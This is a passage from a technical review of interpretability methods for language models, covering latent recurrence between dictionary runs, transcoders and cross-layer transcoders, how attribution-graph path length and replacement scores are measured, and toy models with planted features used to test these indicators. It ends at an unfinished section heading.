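Latents at different layers may not match because the layers contain different features, or because the dictionaries represent the same features differently. Researchers measure the second effect by training two dictionaries on the same layer, changing only the random starting weights.

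*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how many transcoder latents recurred between two runs at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. It counted a latent as recurring if the other run had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

| Latents in each transcoder | Latents that recur | Share of latents | Share of all activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
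| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

Even with the smallest dictionary, about 70 percent of latents have no strong match on the same layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found a similar problem in SAEs. Only 30 percent of latents were shared between runs of an SAE with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP of Llama 3 8B. SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest latents varied more between runs than those with a sparsity penalty, even at the same sparsity. *Position* (2025), which argues that interpretability research should prioritize consistent features, matched latents one-to-one between two runs on layer 8 of Pythia-160M. For SAEs with JumpReLU, matched latents had an average similarity of about 0.50, and the similarity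 was higher for latents that were active more often.

A match rate between layers therefore needs a baseline from two training runs on the same layer, with the same training setup, dictionary size and matching rule. Suppose 25 percent of the latents at layer 21 match a latent at layer 22. If only 30 percent match between two runs on layer 22, then 25 percent is close to the most we could expect even if both layers had the same features. If 90 percent match between the two runs, the layers differ a great deal.

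Dividing one rate by the other gives only a rough correction, because the latents that recur are not a random sample. In the smallest Gemma transcoder, 7,600 of the 9,800 recurring latents closely match a single neuron of the original MLP. Each neuron belongs to one layer, so the latents that recur most reliably on one layer may be especially unlikely to have copies at another.

Two dictionaries can also describe the same structure without any of their latents matching. Suppose one dictionary represents a plane in activation space with three latents pointing 120 degrees apart, and the other has the same arrangement rotated by 60 degrees. Each latent's closest counterpart has a similarity of only 0.5, so none match at a threshold of 0.7. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found a similar pattern across many SAEs, where latents that failed to recur were concentrated in lower-dimensional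 subspaces that did. Each of these latents contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. A low match rate can therefore understate how much two layers share, though much of what it misses may matter little to the model's output.

The starting weights can create false matches too. In a Gemma 3 4B transcoder that keeps a fixed number of active latents, the encoders of latents that match no neuron had a median similarity of 0.48 to their random starting weights, and many stayed above 0.8. If the dictionaries for two layers start from the same random weights, and two corresponding encoders each keep a similarity of 0.9 to that start, they will have a similarity of about 0.81 to each other even if training changed them in unrelated ways. Using a different random start for each layer avoids this.

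Interpretability scores may not reveal such latents. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs that had to stay close to their random starting weights scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

### Larger dictionaries, more latents

Duplicate counts also depend on the size of the dictionaries, so they can change even when the model stays the same. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, each for a particular context. If the SAEs at all four layers split the persistent feature A in the same three ways, they have 12 latents in three groups, with nine duplicates instead of three. If each SAE splits A differently, the narrower latents may not match at all.

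When Lawson and colleagues increased the number of latents in multi-layer SAEs, two measures of how widely latents are active across layers moved in opposite directions. The variance of a latent's activity over layers became a larger share of the total variance, which suggests more activity at multiple layers. But the average number of layers at which a latent was active on at least 0.1 percent of tokens decreased.

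Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, tested a method that avoids this kind of growth. They decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, instead of its activations. The method writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. Training is designed to minimize the number of subcomponents needed on each token. It also requires that removing any combination of the unneeded ones, wholly or partly, barely changes the model's output.

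The second requirement discourages splitting. Suppose the method replaced one subcomponent with ten narrow ones that write in similar directions, and marked only one as necessary on each token. Training checks many partial removals, including some that leave several of the other nine active. In those cases, the output would be too large and would probably point in the wrong direction.

Bushnaq and colleagues ran the method at four capacities, from half to four times the size of their main decomposition. In every run, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were live, meaning they activated at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also stayed about the same. By contrast, the number of live latents in PLTs and CLTs grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

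To check that the extra latents came from splitting, Bushnaq and colleagues compared dictionaries of 4,000 and 32,000 latents. In the smaller PLT, 57 percent of live latents had more than one match (a decoder similarity above 0.5) in the larger one. Only 2.7 percent of subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. The detailed results come from one small model, but the researchers report the same pattern in toy models and a smaller language model.

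The method finds a stable number of subcomponents, but not necessarily the same ones each time. Between runs with different random starts, the average similarity of a subcomponent's vectors to their closest counterparts was about 0.5, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer. These figures are not comparable with the match rates for Gemma 3 4B, because they average the best similarities and do not require encoder and decoder to match together. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, so they are unsure how much weight to give consistency between runs.

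Counting subcomponents also does not measure how many of them are copies across layers. Each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, so a feature that four MLPs form jointly still needs subcomponents in all four. Grouping these subcomponents again requires choosing a matching rule. The paper's own clustering method tends to merge subcomponents that are necessary on the same inputs, so it could also merge two steps of a computation that usually occur together.

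### Carried forward or computed again

If the baseline is suitable and the dictionary size is fixed, a high duplicate count for the residual stream can show that the same content is readable at several layers. In that case, a graph with a separate latent for each layer overstates the number of distinct features. The count can't show whether later layers carried that content forward or computed more of it.

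This is partly because cosine similarity and correlation both ignore scale. In the four-layer model, the only sign in the stream that later layers contributed to A is that A grows stronger, and neither matching rule detects that growth.

The direction rule is also biased towards features that later layers don't change, because their copies match exactly. If a layer rewrites a feature along a new direction, the new latent may not match the old one, and the count would then miss a copy that took some computation to produce.

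Duplicates among PLT latents are better evidence that several layers contribute to a feature, because passive persistence can't produce them. But they occur both when later layers amplify an existing feature and when several layers form one jointly, so they don't distinguish between the two.

Later layers read the A that earlier layers wrote in only one of these two cases, amplification, but comparing encoders doesn't reliably show which case holds. On ordinary text, the original input that leads layer 1 to write A is still in the stream at layer 2, alongside A. An encoder that reads either one predicts the MLP's output equally well, so training doesn't favor the one that the model uses.

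## What does path length in an attribution graph measure?

Decoder norms, joint fitting and duplicate counts describe where a feature appears or which layers write it, but not what those layers read. An attribution graph adds this by linking each active latent, for one prompt, to the tokens and earlier latents that activated it. In amplification, the later copies of A should have links from the earlier copies, while in joint formation every copy should have a link from the token. Path length summarizes the graph as the average number of links between the input and the output.

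### Building the graph

The procedure comes from Ameisen and colleagues. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, an open-source version that works on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

Building an attribution graph starts with replacing all the model's MLPs with transcoders. The resulting replacement model only roughly approximates the original. With the largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the 18-layer model, its top prediction matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the original.

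To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. At every layer and token, they add an error term, which is the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoders' reconstruction. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws from each earlier token, and the normalization denominators, which the model divides the stream by to rescale it. The local replacement model then behaves identically to the original on that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this is true only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

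With all this fixed, the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' thresholds. Each latent's input before its threshold is a sum of contributions, and each contribution becomes an edge in the graph. The nodes are the tokens, the latents active at each token, the error terms, and the most likely next tokens, which serve as outputs. Error nodes have no incoming edges because nothing in the graph explains where the errors came from.

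In a model without attention, the edge from latent $s$, which reads at layer $\ell_s$, to latent $t$, which reads at layer $\ell_t$, has the weight

$$w_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_{s,\ell}\cdot e_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,\ell}$ is what it writes at layer $\ell$ per unit of activation, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the target. For a PLT latent, the sum has one term. For a CLT latent, it covers every layer that the latent writes to before the target reads. In the amplification case, the latent at layer 3 receives one edge of 0.25 from layer 1 and another from layer 2, which add up to the 0.5 of A that it finds in the stream.

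Frozen attention moves information between tokens by a fixed linear map, so the sum for an edge also includes terms for the information that attention heads carry from the source to the target.

### From edges to an average

Edges differ widely in weight, so counting all paths equally would make little sense. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the inputs of each node so that they sum to 1:

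$$W_{t,s} = \frac{|w_{s\to t}|}{\sum_r |w_{r\to t}|}.$$

The strength of a path is the product of these values along it. The matrix $W^2$ gives the combined strength of all two-link paths between each pair of nodes, $W^3$ does the same for three-link paths, and so on. Adding up all the powers gives the influence matrix,

$$V = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = (I-W)^{-1} - I,$$

which measures how much each node influences every other node by any route. The sum is finite because edges only run forward through the model.

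For path length, we keep the powers separate. Let $p_k$ be the total strength of the $k$-link paths from all tokens to the output, and let $R$ be the sum of $p_k$ over all lengths. Weighting each length by its share of the influence gives

$$\text{average path length} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_k k\,p_k.$$

Average path length and $R$ can be interpreted as properties of a random walk that starts at the output and moves backwards. At each node, the walk moves to one of that node's inputs with probability equal to the input's share. It ends at a token or an error node. $R$ is the probability that it ends at a token, and average path length is the expected number of moves in walks that do.

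### Lengths in the four-layer model

Suppose that the dictionaries make no errors, that the output reads only the finished feature (A, or C in the multi-step case), and that the later layers in amplification read only A. The average lengths are then:

| Case | PLTs | CLT with one latent per feature |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 2 | 2 |
| Amplification | 3.08 | 2 |
| Joint formation | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step computation | 3 | 3, or 2 if the CLT skips B |

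Only the amplification figure needs a calculation. The latent at layer 1 is one link from the token. The latent at layer 2 takes input only from layer 1, so it is two links away. The latent at layer 3 takes half its input from layer 1 and half from layer 2, so its average distance from the token is 1 + (1 + 2)/2 = 2.5. The latent at layer 4 takes input equally from the first three layers, so its average distance is 1 + (1 + 2 + 2.5)/3 = 2.83. The output takes a quarter of its input from each of the four layers, so its average distance is 1 + (1 + 2 + 2.5 + 2.83)/4 = 3.08.

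Average path length in PLT graphs differs between amplification and joint formation, which none of the other indicators can distinguish. This works only if each PLT latent depends on the same inputs as the MLP it imitates, which training doesn't guarantee. If the latents at layers 2 to 4 took half their input from A and half from the token, the average path length would fall to 2.45 even though the model only amplifies.

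Path length also doesn't separate amplification from multi-step computation. Their values, 3.08 and 3, are too close to distinguish in practice, so someone has to look at the latents along the path and judge whether they represent the same feature. Joint formation gets the lowest value in the table even though it involves all four layers, because path length measures how many steps have to happen in order, not how many layers take part.

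Even as a measure of order, it grows slowly. If $n$ layers amplify a feature equally and each reads all the earlier copies, the average length is

$$1 + \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}\right).$$

With 17 layers, the number that have MLPs in the 18-layer model, the path length would be only 4.44. Most of the influence skips layers because the residual stream carries the early copies directly to every later layer.

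Some steps can't be merged without causing errors. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from addition. A latent for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If it reads the two numbers directly, its value before the threshold is applied is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. The values for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore add up to the same total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so a latent that is active for both correct pairs must also be active for at least one of the wrong ones. To avoid this error, the graph needs intermediate latents that detect particular combinations of numbers. Ameisen and colleagues found many of these, including one for numbers ending in 6 and 9. A path from the numbers through one of these latents and a sum latent to the output has at least three links, with a CLT as well as with PLTs.

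### 2.3 links against 3.7

Ameisen and colleagues compared a CLT with a set of PLTs for the 18-layer model, each with 10 million latents. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which calls for "Denmark", the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. These averages seem to cover only this prompt, not the whole evaluation set of 260 prompts, because they appear next to links to the individual graphs. They also plotted influence by path length for the whole set, and they call the shorter paths one of the most important advantages of CLTs.

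The PLT graph for this prompt contains a path of length 7 consisting only of Copenhagen latents. In the CLT graph, latents that read at layer 1 replace the whole chain. If the chain only repeats one feature, the shorter graph is easier to read and loses little. It is also less fragile, because when the PLT for one layer lacks a Copenhagen latent, the chain breaks there and the researcher can't trace it further back.

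But in the PLT graph, some of the Copenhagen latents also activate a latent for Denmark, and Copenhagen and Denmark latents then reinforce each other at successive layers. This interaction is missing from the CLT graph. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that, to the extent that the original model does this too, the CLT misrepresents its mechanism. The PLT graph is also a reconstruction, so we can't tell from the two graphs alone which one is right.

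The difference of 1.4 links doesn't settle it either. In the four-layer model, merging an amplified feature shortens the average path by 1.08 links, and skipping a real step shortens it by 1. (Whether CLTs skip steps in language models needs evidence of its own.)

The graph can contain a seven-step chain even though its average path length is 3.7, because the average includes short paths that bypass the chain. If seven layers amplified Copenhagen equally and each read all the earlier copies equally, the average would be 3.59, and the path through all seven would carry 1/5,040 of the influence. A path like this stood out in the real graph, which suggests that each layer relied mostly on recent copies. Growth of the residual stream could explain this, because later copies must be larger to stay legible. If each layer in the four-layer amplification case wrote twice as much A as the one before,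 the average length would rise from 3.08 to 3.77, even though the same layers would read the same feature in the same order.

### Replacement and completeness

The probability $R$ from the random walk is called the replacement score. It is the share of the output's influence that traces back to tokens through latents instead of starting at error nodes. The completeness score applies the same idea to single links. It is the share of each node's input that comes from tokens and latents, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. A path traced back from the output through five latents to an error node adds nothing to the replacement score, but its first five links still count towards completeness.

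For a second prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues report these scores with the same two dictionaries:

| | CLT | PLTs |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |

The two dictionaries lose almost the same share of influence to errors at each link, yet their replacement scores are far apart. Path length can explain most of this difference. If every node gets a share $c$ of its input from tokens and latents, a path of $k$ links keeps $c^k$ of its strength. The CLT's replacement score of 0.61 then corresponds to about 2.2 links at $c = 0.80$, and the other dictionary's score of 0.37 corresponds to about 4.0 links at $c = 0.78$. These estimates are close to the measured lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, although those come from a different prompt. A CLT can therefore have a much higher replacement score mainly because its paths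 have fewer links at which to lose influence to errors, so the score is poor evidence that the model uses the shorter paths.

A graph can have a high replacement score without short paths or transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that if the nodes are the model's own neurons and the graph includes all of them, there is no reconstruction error and the score is 1.0. Transcoders can reach high scores with fewer active units. With between 10 and 100 active units, the transcoders from Gemma Scope scored higher than the strongest neurons alone, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents did not.

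The replacement score can also fall when the transcoders imitate the model's predictions better. In one experiment from the 2025 replication by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their collaborators, fine-tuning a set of skip PLTs for GPT-2 to match the original model's predictions more closely reduced the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20. The replacement score still fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

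### Errors remove the longest paths first

Average path length includes only the paths that reach a token. Longer paths pass through more nodes, so they are more likely to end at an error node instead, which makes the average lower than it would be in a complete graph.

Take amplification with PLTs again, and suppose that every node after the first latent gets a fixed share of its input from errors:

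| Share of input from errors | Replacement score | Average path length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 3.08 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 2.94 |
| 50% | 0.27 | 2.68 |

The model is the same in every row. If real errors behave like this, the PLT average of 3.7 links underestimates path length by more than the CLT average of 2.3 does, so the true difference between the two kinds of graph is larger than 1.4 links.

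Errors can also hide a computation completely. If the dictionary has no latent for B in the multi-step case, everything that MLP 1 writes becomes an error, and the latent for C has an error node as its only input. The graph then has no path from the token to the output. Ameisen and colleagues saw something close to this when Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's collaborators report that error nodes also block the important circuits in many of their graphs.

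### Which dictionary, and how many latents

Because of these errors, a better dictionary can produce longer paths. When a larger dictionary has a latent for a step that a smaller one left in the error, the graph gains a link. Feature splitting alone doesn't lengthen paths. If three narrow latents replace A at each layer, the random walk has more possible routes but takes the same number of moves.

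The number of layers that have dictionaries limits how long a path can be. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs of long conversations from SAEs at only four layers of a Qwen model, at roughly 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent of its depth. If every link runs from an earlier layer to a later one, a path can have at most five links, even counting those from the input and to the output, however many steps the model's computation takes.

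Training also affects how many latents are active in each layer. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs for the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base that activate 360 latents per token. In one version, each layer always has 10 active latents. In another, only the total is fixed, so the number in each layer can vary. In that version, layer 16 had an average of 14.4 active latents and the last layer only 0.9, because latents from earlier layers already reconstruct part of what the last layers write. This version reconstructed the MLP outputs slightly better and had higher replacement and completeness scores. It also leaves fewer nodes near the output for a long path to pass through, even though the underlying model is the same.

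### Pruning and signs

A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so researchers prune it before they look at it. Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80 percent of that influence. They then keep the edges that account for 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges. On one acronym prompt, a threshold of 95 percent left 236 nodes, the default 80 percent left 55, and 70 percent left 27.

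Pruning tends to shorten an amplification chain. In the four-layer model, the latents at layers 1 to 4 have influences of 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25 on the output. The first two account for 72 percent of the total and the first three for 88 percent, so a threshold of 80 percent removes the latents at layers 3 and 4. If we treat the removed latents' contributions as error, as Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's collaborators do when they score pruned graphs, the average length drops from 3.08 to 2.5. Ameisen and colleagues calculated their path lengths before pruning, but anyone who counts links in a published diagram counts only those left after pruning.

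The absolute values in $W$ cause a different distortion. Suppose the output receives 0.5 from a latent at the end of a two-link path, and +1 and −1 from two latents that each end a four-link path. The last two cancel, so removing both would leave the output unchanged. But they make up 80 percent of the output's total input in $W$, which raises the average path length from 2 to 3.6. Setting negative edges to zero, an alternative that Ameisen and colleagues mention, would still give 3.33, because it removes the −1 but keeps the +1 that it cancelled.

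### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph records what information attention moved from one token to another, but not why, which is its largest omission. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph contains direct edges from latents for the token "Sally" to latents that promote saying "Sally", and to the output itself. In effect, it shows only that the model answered "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier.

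On prompts like this, small attention-only models pick out "Sally" with induction heads, which attend to it because "Aunt" came before it and "Aunt" is also the current word. This takes at least two operations in order, because the model has to record at "Sally" what the previous word was before it can use that record to find "Sally". The graph has no links for either operation, because their result is an attention pattern, and the graph treats attention patterns as constants.

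The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traces the answer "B" to latents that respond to text following "(B)", but leaves out how the model determined that 1945 was correct. A short path here means most of the reasoning went into choosing where to attend.

Frozen attention also shortens the paths that the graph does include. An edge sums every linear route from source to target, and a route can pass through several attention heads at successive layers. Information that moves from one token to a second and then to a third therefore crosses only one edge if no latent reads it on the way. When a layer enlarges the residual stream, normalization scales down the features already there, but no edge represents this effect because the normalization denominators are frozen.

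*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to explain attention patterns in terms of interacting features and add this information to attribution graphs. Adding the missing steps would presumably lengthen many paths. Draye and colleagues still freeze attention in their 2026 software and list attention attribution as an important next step.

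### Path lengths in open models

Work on open models has mostly reported replacement and completeness scores instead of path lengths. Draye and colleagues give a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 for CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The estimate used above gives about 4.3 links for these scores, but rounding alone could put the true value anywhere from 3 to 6. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2026) reports replacement scores between 0.75 and 0.8 for CLTs on models with 4, 12 and 16 layers. Path lengths may still differ between these models, because the score also depends on how much each link loses to errors.

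*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports path lengths for circuits in five Pythia models. They rise from 1.71 in the smallest model (70 million parameters) to 2.22 in the largest (1.4 billion). But this is a different measure, based on the shortest route between every pair of connected nodes, regardless of the edges' direction or strength.

This measure gives 1.27 for amplification and 1.47 for joint formation in the PLT graphs of the four-layer model, which reverses their order. In amplification, almost every pair of nodes has a direct edge, so the shortest routes are short even though most of the influence travels along longer ones. In joint formation, the four latents have no edges between them, and the shortest route from one to another runs through the token or the output. The increase across the Pythia models therefore can't be compared with the 2.3 and 3.7 links of Ameisen and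 colleagues, and it doesn't establish that larger models compute in more steps.

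## Do the indicators give the right answer on toy models whose features are known?

The CLT and PLT graphs show different numbers of steps from Copenhagen to Denmark, and nobody knows how many the model itself takes. The other indicators have the same problem, because there is no independent record of how many layers a language model uses to compute a feature. Researchers can only compare one indicator with another, and agreement is weak evidence because indicators often share a source of error. For example, if a CLT has learned to skip a step, its decoder norms and path lengths are both wrong.

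Researchers can test an indicator against a known answer by using a toy model with planted features. If they set the model's weights by hand, they know which layer writes each feature and what that layer reads.

### A Boolean model with two known steps

The toy model mentioned earlier, in which a CLT skips a step, computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is +1 for true or −1 for false, which gives 16 possible combinations. The model has two layers, each with only an MLP. The first MLP has four neurons and the second has one:

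$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

The neuron e is 1 if a is true and b is false, and f is 1 if b is true and a is false. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d, so i is 1 when both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't interfere. This is multi-step computation, because the second layer depends on values that only the first layer supplies. Cutting the connection between the two MLPs breaks the model, whereas under joint formation the model would still work.

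The model's builders trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on the MLP activations for all 16 inputs, with 32 latents per layer. Both reconstructed the activations perfectly. The second-layer PLT reads only e, f, g and h, and is active only when the whole expression is true, like the real neuron. The CLT has eight live latents in the first layer and none in the second.

Those eight latents work as a lookup table. Four of them each respond to one of the four input combinations that make the expression true, and write both the correct intermediate values and the final result. The other four respond when one of the XORs is false and cancel the corresponding intermediate values. A latent can recognize a whole combination in one step. For example,

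$$\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$$

is 1 when a and c are true and b and d are false, and 0 for the other 15 inputs. Four latents of this form add up to i without using e, f, g or h.

The indicators give the following readings for idealized versions of the two dictionaries:

| Indicator | CLT | PLTs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm coherence of the latents that write i | 1.7 out of 2 | 1 | 1, because only layer 2 writes i |
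| Lowest L0 with perfect reconstruction | 0.75 | 1 | No gain, because the layers share no feature |
| Duplicates across layers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Links from the inputs through i to the output | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The norm coherence of 1.7 comes from a lookup latent that writes a vector of length 1.41 at the first layer (two intermediate values of 1) and a vector of length 1 at the second (one value of 1). The PLTs get the right value, but only because a PLT latent can't write to more than one layer. Similarly, functional coherence is 1 for both dictionaries because each latent reads a single layer.

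The L0 figures follow from counting inputs. On 12 of the 16 inputs, at least one neuron fires, so a perfect CLT needs at least one active latent on each of those 12. One is enough if each input has its own latent, which gives 12/16 = 0.75. The first-layer PLT needs the same 0.75, and the second-layer PLT must also be active on the four inputs that make the expression true, which adds 0.25. The CLT can reach its minimum only by skipping the second step, because the single latent active on a true input has to write at the first layer and must therefore read there. The gain from joint fitting is real, but here it measures the skipped step and not any shared feature. (The trained CLT had an L0 of 2, so it skipped the step well before sparsity forced it to.)

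The CLT graph's replacement score would also be perfect, since the CLT has no reconstruction errors. Only the duplicate count gives the right answer for the CLT, and only trivially, because the CLT has no live latents in the second layer to match.

### Is a working lookup table a mistake?

Some readers objected that a single layer can compute this function, so a one-layer CLT is a legitimate solution. One of the builders replied that perfect reconstruction isn't enough, because a CLT is supposed to explain how the original model solves the task, and the original model uses two steps.

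Another reader suggested testing both dictionaries on inputs other than +1 and −1, because they thought an unfaithful dictionary matters only if it mispredicts the model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. The builder agreed that the test was worth doing but thought faithfulness was a stronger requirement. Two models might both multiply numbers perfectly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. Their internal steps would differ even though their outputs matched on every input.

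In the Boolean model, for example, the four lookup latents described above still add up to exactly the same i as the original model when all four inputs can take any value between −1 and 1. The two results differ only outside that range. With a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original gives i = 1 and the lookup gives 0. The trained CLT may differ from the original even within the range, because its thresholds need not match those of this idealized lookup. Matching outputs on new inputs therefore would not rule out a shortcut, although a mismatch would expose one. Setting e, f, g and h to zero before the second layer runs distinguishes the lookup from the original, since the original then always gives 0 and the lookup does not change.

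The experiment's small size is a more serious limitation, because the CLT had 32 latents per layer for only 16 inputs and could have memorized every input separately. With ten XORs instead of two, the two-step model would need 21 neurons, but a lookup table of the same kind would need 1,024 latents just for the final result. Other one-step shortcuts might need fewer. The experiment shows that a CLT can reconstruct a model perfectly and still get its steps wrong, but a dictionary for a language model couldn't do so by giving every possible text its own latent.

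### Mechanisms spread over two or three MLPs

The Boolean model contains only multi-step computation. Research on parameter decomposition, which splits up a model's weights instead of its activations, has produced toy models in which several MLPs contribute to the same function.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a model with 100 input features, each a number between −1 and 1 that is usually zero. A fixed random matrix gives every feature a direction in a residual stream of 1,000 dimensions. Two MLPs with 25 neurons each then have to add ReLU(x) to each feature x, so the model must compute 100 functions with 50 neurons. The trained model computes each function using several neurons from across both MLPs.

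Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the model's weights into components that can each include weights from both MLPs. The components must add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. To check the result, Braun and colleagues calculated each neuron's contribution to a function by multiplying how strongly the input feature affects the neuron by how strongly the neuron affects that feature in the output. For most functions, they found a component that used nearly the same neurons in both MLPs as the original model. The match was less clean than in a version with a single MLP, and more components covered two functions instead of one.

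Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, repeated the test with a method that needs less compute. The method splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, as does its successor, which researchers later applied to a four-layer language model. Bushnaq et al. also added a harder model, with 102 functions and 51 neurons spread over three MLPs. In both models, the method recovered the part of the input weights that belonged to each function, in every MLP. The results varied with the random starting weights, and Bushnaq et al. left the explanation to future work.

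These successes do not show that the method can measure how far a computation spreads, because someone still has to decide which subcomponents from different MLPs form one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues could do this because they knew which input feature each function used, but an indicator of spread has to work without that knowledge. They note that other models will need a clustering algorithm for this step.

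The earlier method is also biased. Its simplicity penalty depends on the rank of a component's weights in each layer, so it can rate a computation as more complex just because it spans two layers. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that this may make widely spread components harder to find. The sparsity penalty for CLTs has the opposite bias, towards latents that write to many layers.

It is also unclear whether the toy models show joint formation or amplification. Each function's output lies along the same direction as its input, so a neuron in the second MLP that reads a feature probably also picks up what the first MLP added to it. The neuron contributions can still give a reference value for where the model writes. If the two MLPs contributed 0.6 and 0.4 of a function's output, the correct norm coherence for the MLP outputs would be 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

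Even the correct decomposition was uncertain, because knowing the task a model was trained on doesn't reveal how the model solves it. In the version with one MLP, attribution-based decomposition split the output weights into 100 components, one per function, while the stochastic method found a single block that is needed for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues think the 100-component answer was wrong because of a poorly chosen setting, but say they originally considered both answers possible.

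### When training finds a different solution

The one-MLP version of this model seemed to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, because its error was lower than if it had computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the rest. An ignored feature has an average squared error of 1/6, so the average squared error for that baseline is 1/12, or 0.083, per feature. Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the model's lower error to a side effect of the architecture.

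The target is x + ReLU(x), and the residual connection is supposed to supply the x. It first maps x into the stream with the random matrix $W_E$ and then reads it back with the transpose of that matrix. The 100 random directions are not exactly perpendicular, so what comes back is slightly mixed:

$$W_E^\top W_E\,x = (I-M)\,x.$$

The MLP has to make up the difference, so its actual target is

$$\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx.$$

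$M$ mixes a little of every feature into every other one. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each entry of $M$ is small. But together the entries give the MLP a second, linear task, and the MLP can lower its error by doing part of that task instead of computing more ReLUs.

When Bhagat and colleagues set $M$ to zero, the model no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. When they trained a model with the mixing term and then continued training without it, the error immediately returned to the baseline. The advantage grew as they made the entries of $M$ larger, up to a typical size of about 0.03. The neurons also read and wrote mostly within the 50 dimensions where $M$ was strongest. Shi and colleagues caution that these curves come from single runs without error bars, and the exact mechanism is still unknown.

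The versions with two and three MLPs have the same embedding, residual connection and task, so the mixing term is part of their target too. Bhagat and colleagues did not test those versions, but some of the neuron sharing across layers may help compute the mixing term. This undermines the assumption that each component computes one of the intended ReLUs and nothing else, but it does not invalidate the parameter decomposition results, which compared the components with the weights the model actually learned.

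Removing the residual connection eliminates the mixing term, but it does not make the model share neurons. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that with the usual squared error, the model still computes half the functions and ignores the others. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors more than many small ones, the model computed all 100 functions about equally well. Ignoring half of the functions would have given a loss about 28 times as high.

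They also worked out how the model does it. Each feature activates its own combination of 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 combinations. The output weights identify the feature from the combination. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested. When they replaced the learned combinations with ones they had designed and set all the weights using three numbers, the loss rose by only about 12 percent.

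This model has one layer, and whether training would find a similar solution across several is an open question. But researchers can use the designed combinations to build cross-layer superposition directly. If a feature uses five neurons, they can put three in one MLP and two in the next. As long as both MLPs read only the original input, the result is the same as with all five in one layer, and the correct spread is known.

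### Existing benchmarks with known features

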